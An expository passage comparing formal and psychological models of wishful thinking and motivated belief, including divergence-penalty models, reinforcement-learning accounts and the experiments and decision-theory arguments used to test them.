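Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.3 to being well prepared, and being sure of it would be worth 1 to her. She then gets a poor mark in a mock exam, which has a probability of 0.2 if she is well prepared and 0.8 if she isn't. With both weights equal to 1, being well prepared gets 0.3 × 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.163 and not being well prepared gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so her new belief that she is well prepared is 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.56) = 0.23. Bayes' rule gives 0.10. She lowers her belief in response to the bad news, but by less than she should.

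| λ | α | Belief that she is well prepared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

A high λ keeps her near her old belief, and a high α makes her follow the evidence. But a higher α doesn't always make her more accurate. At λ = 1 and α = 2, she counts the evidence twice and ends up below the Bayesian answer. She comes close to the Bayesian answer only when λ and α are equal and both large compared with her wish.

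Hyland and Albarracin describe an agent with λ near zero as able to convince itself of whatever it wishes. This is true when accuracy has no weight, but in the last row of the table, where λ is small, the student becomes almost certain of the unwelcome state. With a low λ, her old belief has little influence, and the evidence (ln 4, or 1.39) is stronger than the wish (1).

They ran three sets of simulations and report no human data. In the first, an agent with a prior of 0.3 received evidence ranging from very bad to very good news. Raising λ from 1 to 10 kept the agent's final belief closer to the prior, and raising α over the same range made its belief follow the evidence more closely.

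In the second, an agent chose between two pieces of evidence, one that supported what it wanted to believe but would move it far from its prior, and one that contradicted what it wanted to believe but would move it only a little. The agent chose the welcome evidence when λ was low and switched to the unwelcome evidence above a threshold. When the welcome evidence also required the smaller move, the agent never switched.

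For example, the student might choose between a tutor's glowing report and a slightly disappointing mark. The report has probability 0.9 if she is well prepared and 0.1 if she isn't, while the mark has probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. With α = 2, as in the simulation, she chooses the report when λ = 1 and becomes 99% sure that she is well prepared. When λ = 2, she chooses the mark and ends up 32% sure. She has to know the contents of both before she chooses, so this is more like picking an article by its headline than taking a medical test.

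The third set of simulations, on polarisation, gave two agents the same prior and the same evidence but opposite preferred conclusions. Their final beliefs were far apart when λ or α was low, and converged as either one rose. Under the formula, their log odds differ by 2/λ after one update, whatever the evidence. If both start at 0.5 and read a report that favours neither side, they end at 0.73 and 0.27 when λ is 1. If each new report counts as a fresh update, three such reports take them to 0.95 and 0.05. The simulations cover only single updates, and Hyland and Albarracin leave the effects of time to later work.

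The penalty also depends on how gradually the belief changes. Moving from a belief of 0.3 to one of 0.7 in a single step incurs a penalty of 0.34 nats. Stopping at 0.5 on the way halves the total to 0.17, and ten well-spaced steps reduce it to about 0.03. Hyland and Albarracin conclude that people who want to change someone's mind should proceed in small stages. But someone who moves a little closer to a pleasant belief every day, and treats yesterday's belief as the new starting point, also incurs almost no penalty. A penalty measured from the evidence, as in Caplin and Leahy's first version, can't be reduced by taking smaller steps.

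### Penalising distance from evidence and preference together

The models above that include a penalty weigh an attraction against one divergence. A more literal way to treat motivated inference as minimising the divergence between preferences and beliefs is to penalise the belief q for its distance from both the evidence p and the preference distribution g. None of these models does so, and what follows is a derivation from the definitions. With weight w on preference, the agent minimises

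(1 − w) KL(q ‖ p) + w KL(q ‖ g).

Setting the derivative to zero, as for the tilted belief, makes ln q equal to (1 − w) ln p + w ln g plus a constant, so

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−w) g(x)^w.

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled to sum to one. The evidence gives the student a 0.3 chance of passing, and her preference distribution gives 0.9. The geometric means are √(0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52 for passing and √(0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.26 for failing, so after rescaling, she believes she has a 0.66 chance of passing.

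The table compares this with a tilted belief based on the same preferences and relative weights, so λ = (1 − w)/w.

| Weight on preference | Belief with both divergences | Tilted belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0.90 | Approaching 1 |

As desire comes to dominate, the student's belief approaches her preference distribution, while the tilted belief approaches certainty. They differ because the entropy term in KL(q ‖ g) favours some uncertainty.

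The stopping point has an odd consequence when the evidence is already very favourable, though it might look like an advantage because few people become completely certain that they will get what they want. If the student's marks justified a belief of 0.99, equal weights would lower it to 0.97, while tilting would raise it to 0.999. Under equal weights, wanting to pass would make her less confident of passing, which is the opposite of wishful thinking. The same problem arose with the traveller who turned down a guaranteed week by the sea.

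### Belief as a wager

Francesco Rigoli's *Bayes or Pascal?* (2026) compares belief to the wager of the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain if God exists. In Rigoli's model, which uses no divergence, the mind first unconsciously calculates an unbiased Bayesian probability for each hypothesis. It then works out the expected value of accepting each one, considering what happens if that hypothesis is true and if it is false. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value, and their confidence is the difference between that value and the second highest.

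In one of his examples, the evidence gives climate change a probability of only 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 to someone if it is true and 2 if it is false, so accepting it has an expected value of 3.6. If denying it is worth 2, the person believes in climate change with a confidence of 1.6. The payoffs can also be social. Sally, whose friends ridicule people who worry about the climate, may deny climate change even though an expert has raised her honest estimate of its probability.

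This model doesn't predict optimism. If the student would simply be happier in a world where she passes, she gets that happiness whether or not she expected to pass, so it adds the same amount to both options and cancels out. The choice depends instead on how bad each mistake would be. Rigoli thinks this fits the evidence better than a general optimism bias does.

It can therefore explain fearful beliefs, which the wishful models handle only by reversing a sign. Suppose a patient's honest estimate of the probability that a symptom is serious is 0.1. If the symptom is serious, her loss is 10 if she believes it is and 100 if she dismisses it. If it is harmless, her loss is 5 from worry if she believes it is serious and 0 if she dismisses it. Her expected loss is 5.5 from believing and 10 from dismissing, so she becomes convinced that she is ill.

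But she could avoid most of the loss by seeing a doctor while still thinking that the chance is 0.1. Expected utility theory already justifies caution against unlikely disasters without requiring anyone to believe they will happen. Rigoli uses self-deception to explain why the belief itself changes. People who believe what they say are more convincing, and others punish them less if it turns out to be false. This explanation fits Sally better than a patient worrying alone, who has nobody to convince. His measure of confidence is also odd, because it doubles when every payoff doubles, even if the evidence stays the same.

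### What the penalty stands for

Changing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and Hyland and Albarracin suggest that such energy requirements contribute to stubbornness, though they say it is unclear how much. At body temperature, the minimum is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat, and a human brain uses about 20 joules per second, so the minimum is too small to stop people from changing their minds. Real neurons use far more energy than the minimum, but Hyland and Albarracin have no measurements showing that this energy rises with KL divergence. The effort of changing a belief would also slow every change, including changes towards the truth, so it fits a penalty for departing from an old belief better than a penalty for departing from the evidence.

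Lost accuracy is a clearer cost, and in Brunnermeier and Parker's model it arises because inaccurate beliefs lead to worse decisions. Caplin and Leahy agree that this cost matters but leave it out of their model. Their procrastinator expects delay to cost 0.77 when it actually costs 1.25, and his calculation does not include the difference. Augias and Barreto cite experimental evidence that favours a psychological cost over the cost of bad decisions.

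Social penalties are harder to place in the model. Caplin and Leahy allow p to stand for prevailing opinion, so that people are penalised for being unorthodox. If prevailing opinion is wrong, this penalty keeps people away from the truth. Hyland and Albarracin treat disapproval partly as a penalty for changing one's mind and partly as a reason for liking a belief, so it could enter through either U or λ. They also cite research in which American partisans expected much more backlash for dissenting than they met, so people may overestimate the penalty.

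Caplin and Leahy mainly interpret the penalty as a measure of implausibility, or how easily the evidence would expose a false belief. This interpretation can be tested. If the student overestimates how often she passes mock exams, twenty results are ten times as strong as two as evidence against her belief, so λ should rise with the amount of evidence. People should then be most biased when they have little evidence. The men in Omoto and Borgida's dating study are a counterexample, since they had very little evidence and showed no bias.

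### Whether the agent has to know the truth

Choosing how far to depart from the truth seems to require knowing it. Brunnermeier and Parker's agent uses the true probabilities to choose its beliefs and then acts on different ones. Caplin and Leahy describe this as a kind of divided self, and mention another reading in which parents choose beliefs for their children. Their own agent has a similar problem. In one of their examples, a wishful investor trades with an unbiased one, knows what that investor believes, and chooses to believe something else. A person who knew she had chosen her belief this way would struggle to keep it. Rigoli avoids the difficulty by making the unbiased estimate unconscious.

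The formulas don't always require such an estimate. In Hyland and Albarracin's model, the student multiplies her prior, the evidence and her wish together and arrives at 0.23. She doesn't have to compute the Bayesian answer of 0.10, so she can be biased without ever having had an unbiased estimate. Mayraz's leak works in the same way. In these cases the word "choose" describes only the mathematics, as when we say that light takes the quickest path.

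If people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the losses from acting on it, they should become more accurate when mistakes have worse consequences. If desire biases judgment directly, higher stakes should improve accuracy only if they lead people to gather more information. Mayraz tested this by paying people for accurate forecasts, and larger payments did not reduce their bias.

### How much the models rule out

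If a modeller can choose the utility freely, these models can fit almost any single belief. Suppose the student reports a belief of 0.5 after her poor mark. With both weights at 1, Hyland and Albarracin's model fits this if being sure that she is well prepared has a utility of 2.2 for her. If she reports 0.05, the model fits with a utility of −0.7, as though she wanted to be badly prepared. Doubling the utility and both weights leaves every belief unchanged, so only their ratios affect beliefs, and no set of beliefs is enough to work out all three values.

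Mayraz allows ψ to be negative for pessimists. Caplin and Leahy point out that their model becomes a well-known theory of caution by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent if the sign of the penalty is reversed and the agent looks for the worst plausible belief instead of the best. Caplin and Leahy find evidence for both theories and leave it to future research to determine when each applies. Until then, the two theories together can accommodate an optimist and a pessimist equally well.

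The models make more specific predictions when one person's stakes stay fixed and the evidence changes. Under the KL penalty, a wish multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the evidence. At λ = 1 and a utility of 1, beliefs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 should become 0.23, 0.54 and 0.96 under the KL penalty, and 0.145, 0.405 and 0.945 under the chi-squared penalty. An experimenter could tell these patterns apart by asking for probabilities, provided the stakes are known independently of the reported beliefs, for example because payments are randomly assigned. Choices alone would not be enough, because Burgh and Melo prove that a wishful thinker chooses exactly as an unbiased person with different utilities would.

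## Accounts that need no preference distribution

If modellers can choose the utilities freely, a theory in which people choose their beliefs can fit almost any report, so a simpler mechanism might explain the same reports just as well. Several writers have proposed simpler mechanisms, in which wanting something changes what a person feels, where she looks or which thoughts she pursues, and she then reasons in the ordinary way. She doesn't compare her beliefs with a preference distribution or weigh a pleasant belief against a penalty.

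### Feelings as evidence

In *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible* (2024), the psychologists Melnikoff and Strohminger argue that two groups with identical prior beliefs can read the same evidence, follow Bayes' rule and reach opposite conclusions. When people set a goal, they start to have feelings that others don't, and these feelings tend to support the conclusion that suits the goal. The informative part of these feelings is the affective prediction error, the difference between the feeling a person expected and the one she had.

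Suppose two law students draw lots to defend or prosecute a man in a mock trial. After reading the file, each gives him a 0.5 chance of being innocent. The defender expected to feel neutral about him but finds that she has warmed to him. A simple version of the calculation is

new odds of innocence = old odds × P(feeling | innocent) / P(feeling | guilty).

If she thinks such warmth is twice as likely towards an innocent man as towards a guilty one, her probability that he is innocent moves to 0.67. The prosecutor finds that he dislikes the man and, by the same reasoning, moves to 0.33. Someone who had seen only the file would call them both biased.

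The defender calculates correctly, but her factor of two rests on a mistaken idea of where her feelings come from. She drew her side by lot and would have warmed to a guilty man just as readily. If she knew this, she would treat the feeling as equally likely whether he was guilty or innocent, and she would stay at 0.5. She would also have expected the warmth, so there would be no prediction error to learn from.

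Feelings are often some evidence, though. Steven Byrnes (2023) points out in *Valence & Beliefs* that good qualities tend to go together, so someone who likes a company's mufflers has some reason to expect its tyres to be good. The defender's habit of treating feelings as evidence is sensible, but she mistakenly applies it to a feeling with an unusual cause. If she gains experience of arguing assigned sides, she might learn to expect the warmth, and the bias should then fade. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025), which includes reanalyses of data from 4,607 people, reports signs that people do learn to predict their feelings. But the signs depended on introspection and were unrelated to social choices, so it is unclear how much this learning affects what people do.

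Melnikoff and Strohminger tested their model in five experiments and found that affective prediction errors moved beliefs towards what participants wanted. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, checked the results against the original data. They fully reproduced the first two experiments, but had to infer the statistical models from the published results and rewrite part of the code. They only partly reproduced the third and fifth. They found no data or code for the fourth, because the folder labelled as the fourth seemed to contain the fifth experiment's files. The findings of the first three experiments held when they included participants who had been excluded for failing attention checks. These checks support the original calculations, especially for the first two experiments, but they involved no new participants.

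A tilted belief could also account for both law students' reports. If winning is worth 0.69λ to each of them, each student's wish doubles the odds for their own side, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. We therefore can't tell from the reports whether a wish or a feeling produced them. An experimenter could find out by changing the feeling and leaving the wish alone. Suppose the defender learns that a pill made her feel warm towards everyone. If she was using the warmth as evidence, she should return to 0.5. A tilted belief would stay at 0.67, because she wants to win as much as before.

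Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, ran four studies of this general kind. He proposed that having a stake in an event is arousing, and that people mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. The theory predicts that people will overestimate the likelihood of bad events as well as good ones, and they did so in his studies, the last of which was with soccer fans. It could thus explain fearful beliefs without assuming that anyone wishes to be afraid. However, FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry for the paper, lists one later attempt, by de Molière and Harris (2016), who could not reproduce the effect and whose combined analysis favoured no effect. This counts against arousal as the cause. Melnikoff and Strohminger's account relies on whether a feeling is better or worse than expected, so it needs its own test with a pill or something similar.

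### Thoughts reinforced like actions

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, starts from how animals learn from reward. They do more of whatever turned out better than expected and less of whatever turned out worse. If lions maul you in Lion Country, you should become less inclined to plan trips there. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so a visual system that learned this way would learn not to recognise lions. Alexander therefore supposes that reward trains the "behavioral" regions of the brain but not the "epistemic" ones.

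Some actions serve to find something out, such as turning your head when you see a large yellowish blob from the corner of your eye. Opening a budgeting program when you suspect that you are behind on your taxes is another, and many people put that off while their finances get worse. Alexander speculates that the brain handles novel matters such as taxes and politics partly on circuits that reward can train. If reward trained all the circuits involved, a man could come to believe that his taxes were done, and a letter from the tax office would not change his mind. If it trained only a few, he would learn not to check. In politics he might also learn which sources to avoid, how little to update on an unwelcome fact and when to make excuses.

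Alexander published the replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. A commenter called Fox objected that a good learner compares actions given the state it is already in. Once there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and it doesn't matter that a day without lions would have been nicer. A learner that is unsure of its state should compare actions given its beliefs, provided these are roughly Bayesian. Suppose the blob has a 5% chance of being a lion, the fright of seeing a lion is a loss of 1, and failing to see one is a loss of 100. The expected loss is 0.05 from looking and 5 from not looking, so a good learner looks.

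Fox thought that people leave tax letters closed mainly because the unpleasantness of opening them outweighs the benefit they expect. They would then be avoiding information without holding a false belief, like the patient who declined a medical test and still thought she had a 0.5 chance of being ill. Alexander agreed that perfect Bayesians would behave as Fox described, but doubted that he was one. While on a diet, he had visited friends who sometimes left brownies on their kitchen counter. He found himself checking the edge of the counter while not looking at the part where brownies were most likely to be. This makes no sense as a way to find brownies, but it could be a compromise between two trained impulses.

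Other commenters argued that vision stays accurate because failing to see a lion is much worse than the unpleasantness of seeing one. Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. The investor feels clever and rich when he sees a green arrow, and stupid and poor when he sees a red one. He would suffer no consequences for misreading the arrow, yet he doesn't start to hallucinate green ones. Alexander took this as a sign that reward doesn't train perception directly. He allowed that reward might still shape vision through broad principles, in which case misreading the arrow would require changes that made the investor's sight worse in general.

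Divergence models can accommodate the investor too. When a red arrow is in plain view, the probability of "green" given the evidence might be one in a million. A wish strong enough to multiply the odds by 20 would raise this to only one in 50,000.

Divergence models have more trouble with the effects of personal history. Suppose two investors have the same holdings, hopes and forecasts, but one has mostly seen losses when he checked his portfolio and the other has mostly seen gains. If checking is a trained habit, the first investor should check less often. In a divergence model, they should behave identically, because only their present beliefs and preferences enter the calculation. A modeller could add a preference against checking that grows with each loss seen, but this would simply add reinforcement learning to the model.

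Alexander also likes the theory because, if reward already trains thoughts, evolution didn't need to build a separate mechanism for self-deception. People often explain self-deception as Rigoli does, by saying that sincere believers are more convincing. Alexander replied that this explains why the trait would be useful but not how some 20,000 genes, most of them involved in basic tasks in cells, could build it.

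### Searching for thoughts that feel good

In Byrnes's model, the brain learns about the world by predicting what its senses will deliver next and correcting its errors. Someone who opens an empty wallet learns that it is empty, however much he wanted cash. Reward can't train this kind of learning, but it does govern which thoughts he keeps. Each thought has a "valence", roughly how good or bad it seems, and the brain tends to keep the good ones and throw out the bad ones.

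This still lets desire influence belief, because people choose much of what they learn from. In one of Byrnes's examples, a man wants to believe that socialists are violent. He can't just decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50 and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. He needs to avoid thinking about it because a one-sided search doesn't bias someone who allows for it. In Byrnes's model, the man doesn't allow for it because the thought that he is fooling himself is unpleasant, so he drops it.

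Searches of memory and imagination work in the same way. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the pleasant idea of an open coconut in mind while looking for a method, which makes it easy to keep looking. Someone looking for ways their own design might fail has to keep an unpleasant idea in mind and will want to stop at the first excuse, so companies give the job to a "red team", whose members want to find faults. The model explains why Kunda's subjects looked for reasons, which the tilted belief does not explain. It also fits the dating study in Kunda's review, since the men had almost nothing to search.

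Suppose the student has taken 20 mock exams and passed six, which supports a belief of 0.3 that she will pass the real one. Her passes are pleasant to think about, so she recalls each with probability 0.9, but she recalls each failure with probability only 0.3. On average she remembers 5.4 passes and 4.2 failures, and if she takes her memories at face value, she puts her probability of passing at 0.56. Her selective memory has multiplied the odds by three, as a tilted belief would at λ = 0.91 if passing is worth one unit of utility. But if a teacher has her count all 20 results, selective recall predicts that she returns to 0.3, while the tilted belief stays at 0.56.

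One of Alexander's commenters, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, suggested that a thought's salience, or how much attention it gets, is the probability that it is right multiplied by the value of its being right. A plan with a 0.1 chance of earning 100 has a salience of 10, and a plan with a 0.9 chance of earning 5 has a salience of 4.5, so the long shot attracts more thought. A person can think about a long shot all day and still know that it is unlikely to succeed, so salience differs from a tilted belief, although the formula looks similar.

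Anxious thoughts are the obvious difficulty. A parent whose child is late home imagines an accident, then an arrest, then a murder, and wants none of them. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which forces the parent's mind back to the anxiety as an itch forces it back to an arm. He also notes that people sometimes want to fail, like small children who make a show of being unable to do something they have been asked to do alone. Both points are plausible, but together they let the model fit both hopeful and fearful conclusions, much as economists can make their models do by reversing the sign of a parameter. Testing the model would require measuring what a person wants, and whether her attention is voluntary, before asking what she believes.

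### Two planners in one head

In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, John Wentworth explains motivated reasoning as one part of the mind fooling another. An old, emotional planner looks for whatever will feel good soon, while a newer one considers the long term, including reputation and other people's reactions. When someone is playing Civilization and the long-range planner decides it's time for bed, the short-range planner tries out thoughts on the rest of the brain until one keeps the game going. "This turn isn't a natural stopping point" sometimes works. The short-range planner needs no concept of deception to do this, because it is only producing outputs that lead to something pleasant, as it always has.

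Wentworth accepts that fooling oneself sometimes helps in persuading others. Someone who is two hours late to pick up a partner can defend the delay better if he believes it was justified. But Wentworth doesn't think this benefit explains motivated reasoning, which he believes did more harm than good even among our ancestors. The Civilization player has nobody to persuade, and people make excuses for themselves when an apology would serve them better. He suggests that general long-range planning is so recent in human evolution that the two planners haven't yet evolved ways to cooperate. Byrnes replied beneath the essay that motivated reasoning needs no such explanation, just as nobody has to explain why humans can't fly. Any mind that plans by looking for good thoughts will discover that it can avoid bad ones. He also asked how anyone could tell whether dogs and mice do the same. Wentworth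 says that finding motivated reasoning in many other mammals would be much better evidence that it is useful.

Desire here changes which arguments reach the long-range planner. A modeller could give each planner its own preference distribution and let one choose among excuses that the other might accept. A model with a single belief and a single penalty would miss the account's main feature, which is that the bias serves a decision. Suppose a nurse has to work a night shift and has a 0.9 chance of being tired the next day, which has a utility of −3. She has no choice to argue for, so if Wentworth is right, she should estimate 0.9, whereas a tilted belief at λ = 1 would be 0.31. The conjecture that brains mislabel what they control also ties bias to decisions, but it does not explain the player's excuses.

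A commenter objected that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket and competitors overrate their chances of winning, apparently without any short-term reward. One reply is that the belief itself feels good. The short-range planner would then pursue pleasant beliefs for their own sake, while the long-range planner would resist implausible ones. This is close to a model in which people choose their beliefs subject to a penalty, which here would be whatever is needed to get a thought past the long-range planner.

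### When everyone sees the same evidence

Mayraz showed participants a historical price chart and asked them to predict a later price. All of them earned a bonus for accuracy, and each also received an award that either rose or fell as the price rose. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones, although they had a reason to lean the other way, since correctly predicting bad news would have paid a bonus when their award was small. The bias was smaller for charts that left less uncertainty. Selective search alone has difficulty explaining this result because participants had all the evidence in front of them, although some may have looked longer at the parts of the chart they liked. The result is also hard to explain with Wentworth's account, because participants had no decision about the asset to justify.

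Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. The effect was larger for more ambiguous patterns. Higher pay for accuracy reduced it only where more effort could make a pattern clearer. Alexander's red arrow is unambiguous, so his investor and these participants may differ only in how ambiguous their evidence is.

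Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking when the stakes were monetary gains. This is a problem for the tilted belief, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every utility. Losing 10 instead of nothing should therefore distort belief as much as gaining nothing instead of 10, unless the loss matters far more to people or λ depends on whether the stakes are gains or losses. The finding is also hard to explain if people simply treat feelings as evidence, because unexpected dread ought to make a shock seem more likely. It fits better with their idea that people use wishful thinking to relieve anxiety.

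Desire may influence a prediction at more than one point. Strueder and Park, in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, analysed people's predictions with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to decide. Participants needed less evidence to predict an outcome they wanted, and more readily interpreted evidence as supporting it. Thagard and Kunda had built the lower evidence requirement into their program.

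Zhongheng Qiao's experiment in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* controlled the evidence most tightly. A computer randomly chose one of two carts, then chose urn X or urn Y from it. Participants saw a ball from the chosen urn and reported how likely it was that the urn was X. They knew the mix of colours in every urn but not which cart the computer had used, so the same ball could support either conclusion. In some rounds they earned more if the urn was X, which raised their reported belief in X by 1.7 percentage points on average.

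Participants varied widely around this average. More than 60% reasoned roughly as Bayesians, averaging over the two carts, and their beliefs moved by only 0.5 points. About 17% picked the cart that best explained the ball and ignored the other, and their beliefs moved by 8.4 points.

Suppose the ball is purple and both urns are equally likely beforehand. In cart A, purple balls make up 80% of urn X and 30% of urn Y. In cart B, they make up 40% of X and 80% of Y. Cart B explains the ball slightly better, so someone who picks a single cart chooses B and believes in X with probability 0.33. If a preference for X multiplies that urn's weight by 1.3, cart A becomes the better explanation and this person's belief in X rises to 0.78. For someone who averages over the carts, the same preference raises the belief only from 0.52 to 0.59.

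Complete evidence therefore removes most of the bias in people who weigh every explanation, and leaves much more in people who settle on one. Byrnes's account could explain this if the search it describes covers explanations as well as facts. A divergence model could also explain it, since Qiao's own theory tilts the weights towards preferred states. Neither explanation is secure, because the effect should have been larger when the two carts explained the ball almost equally well, and the estimates were in that direction but not statistically significant. The results of earlier experiments that attached payments to neutral events also conflict. Qiao reports that Barron (2021) found roughly Bayesian updating with no significant tilt towards good news.

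Wishful reasoning also depends on how soon people learn the truth, or expect to. Byrnes observes that few people reason wishfully about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, whereas a mistaken political belief rarely does its holder any direct harm. He thinks quick feedback trains honest habits. Drobner (2022), whose tables and figures Batmanov and Grigoryeva fully reproduced, found that people updated optimistically about their own performance when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, and neutrally when they did. Trained habits could explain this, but people could also be choosing to enjoy optimism only while nothing can contradict it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving people many rounds of immediate feedback and then announcing that there will be no more. People with a habit of accuracy should stay accurate for a while,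 whereas people who choose beliefs for pleasure should become optimistic at once.

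## Whether choices and reports can separate belief from preference

Testing any of these accounts requires a measure of what people believe that doesn't also reflect what they want. Economists often infer beliefs from choices because people have money at stake when they bet but not when they answer a survey. But a choice depends on both belief and preference, so different combinations of the two can produce the same choices.

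### When money is worth more in one outcome

Suppose the student can choose between a ticket that pays £10 if she passes and one that pays £4 if she fails. She takes the first, and would switch only if the second paid more than £4.29. If a pound is worth the same to her whether she passes or fails, she must think she has a 0.3 chance of passing.

But she might instead think her chance of passing is 0.6, and need money more if she fails because she would have to pay for a retake. Say a pound is worth 0.5 units of utility after a pass and 1.75 after a fail. A pound promised on a pass is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her, and a pound promised on a fail is worth 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. So she would make the same choices among all such tickets.

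Economists call this state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard way to derive probabilities from choices, gets a single answer by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. That assumption is reasonable for a small bet on tomorrow's weather, but much less safe in research on motivated inference, where people care about the outcomes. Burgh and Melo ran into the same difficulty when they proved that a wishful thinker chooses like an unbiased person with different utilities.

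### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory without bets or prizes, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. In it, an agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The value V of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. If the student values passing at 1 and failing at 0, the news that she will study only algebra is worth 0.60 to her, because that would be her chance of passing. The news that she will divide her time is worth 0.62.

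If we multiply the probability of each proposition by (V + 0.7) and divide its value V by the same amount, the probability of passing rises from 0.3 to 0.51 and its value falls from 1 to 0.59. A student with these new probabilities and values is more confident. She gives herself a 0.78 chance of passing if she studies only algebra and 0.80 if she divides her time, and she values the two plans at 0.46 and 0.47. She disagrees with the original student about almost every probability, but ranks every proposition in the same order.

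In general, if P and V fit a ranking, so do

P′(X) = P(X) [cV(X) + d] and V′(X) = [aV(X) + b] / [cV(X) + d],

provided that ad − bc is positive, cV(X) + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities sum to one. The example uses a = c = 1, b = 0 and d = 0.7. The ranking determines the probabilities uniquely only if values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because c must then be zero.

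The factor V + 0.7 is also the distortion that Burgh and Melo's chi-squared penalty produces at λ = 0.5, so the confident student could be a wishful thinker without her ranking revealing it. An exponential tilt is easier to detect. The ranking stays the same only if the factor is a straight-line function of value, and an exponential curve meets a straight line at no more than two points. Some line always fits if the only grades are pass and fail, but with three or more grades of different value the tilt changes the ranking, as long as the student ranks enough propositions for the change to appear.

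Watching the two students learn doesn't help, because they change their rankings in the same way in response to the same evidence. Preferences may also change independently of beliefs. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) treats a change of preference as a judgment rather than a mechanical result of new information, so a change in someone's choices after news doesn't always reflect a change in belief. The philosopher James Joyce proposed ranking propositions by likelihood as well as by value. This would distinguish the students, since only the confident one thinks she is more likely to pass than fail.

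Vladimir Nesov's 2009 online post *Bayesian Utility* replaces the utility function with a second probability measure, Q. Nesov makes every utility positive, rescales them so that their average is one, and multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility to get Q. The value of a plan is then Q(plan)/P(plan). For the original student, the utilities become 1.7 and 0.7, so Q gives 0.51 to passing and 0.49 to failing, which are exactly the confident student's beliefs. The same distribution can therefore represent one person's preferences and another person's beliefs, and we can't tell from a ranking which it represents. Unlike the usual preference distribution, Q already includes the agent's beliefs, so an outcome she considers impossible gets zero however much she wants it.

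### Desires as beliefs about what is good

If a probability measure can represent desires, perhaps desires are beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) against one version of this idea, in which how much someone wants something equals the probability she assigns to its being good. He returned to the idea in 1996.

Suppose the student thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she will spend next year abroad and a 0.6 probability that going would be good for her, and treats the two as independent. According to the theory, her desire to go is 0.6. She then learns that she will go, or that going would be good for her, or both. This had a probability of 0.8 beforehand, so her belief that going would be good rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. But her desire to go should stay at 0.6, because in Jeffrey's theory it is an average over the ways in which she might go, and the news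 has ruled out only cases in which she stays at home. Her desire and her belief now differ, so they can't be the same thing.

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the relevant belief is conditional, namely how probable she thinks it is that going would be good, supposing that she goes. In the example this probability is 0.6 both before and after the news, so the objection fails. Lewis answered that this is a different theory from the one he had attacked, because it makes everyone desire one fixed thing, goodness, whatever else they believe.

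Price's version has the same form as planning as inference, where a plan's score is the probability that things go well, given the plan. Nesov's measure fits too, because if the probability that things go well is proportional to utility, Q is what the agent would believe on learning that things had gone well. Lewis's argument therefore allows preferences to take the form of probabilities, but rules out a single probability that both changes with evidence as a belief does and equals the strength of a desire. The fixed preferences in most active inference programs avoid this objection because evidence doesn't change them.

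### Choosing what to find out

A richer set of choices might separate belief from preference. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, considers people who care about what they believe as well as about what happens. He notes earlier proofs that observing which information they seek is not enough to identify these preferences if they follow Bayes' rule. Their beliefs after any test average out to the belief they started with, so people with different tastes in beliefs can choose the same tests. He instead uses their choices about which options to have later.

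In one of Salonia's examples, someone divides $10 with a stranger, who will receive only an uncertain fraction of the gift. The giver likes to feel that her gift does good, so she would like to believe that the fraction is high, but this belief would lead her to give more. An experimenter offers her information about the fraction and a chance to fix in advance how much she will give in response to it. If she wants both, she expects to distort the information and act on the distortion. Salonia proves that, with enough choices of this type, an observer can work out her original beliefs, her tastes and how she distorts evidence.

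This works only for people who foresee their own bias. Salonia cites evidence that most people who fail to stick to their plans are at least partly aware of it. But someone who expects to overrate good news has a reason to discount it when it comes, and Kunda's subjects did not notice that their searches were one-sided. The people most affected by motivated inference may be the least likely to restrict their own future choices.

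### Paying for honest reports

Most researchers therefore ask people what they believe and pay them for accuracy. Mayraz used a logarithmic rule, in which the bonus depends on the logarithm of the probability that someone gave to what actually happened. If she believes p and reports q, her expected loss is

α KL(p ‖ q),

where α sets the size of the bonus. The experimenter in effect charges a fixed price for each nat of divergence between belief and report, so an honest report earns the most.

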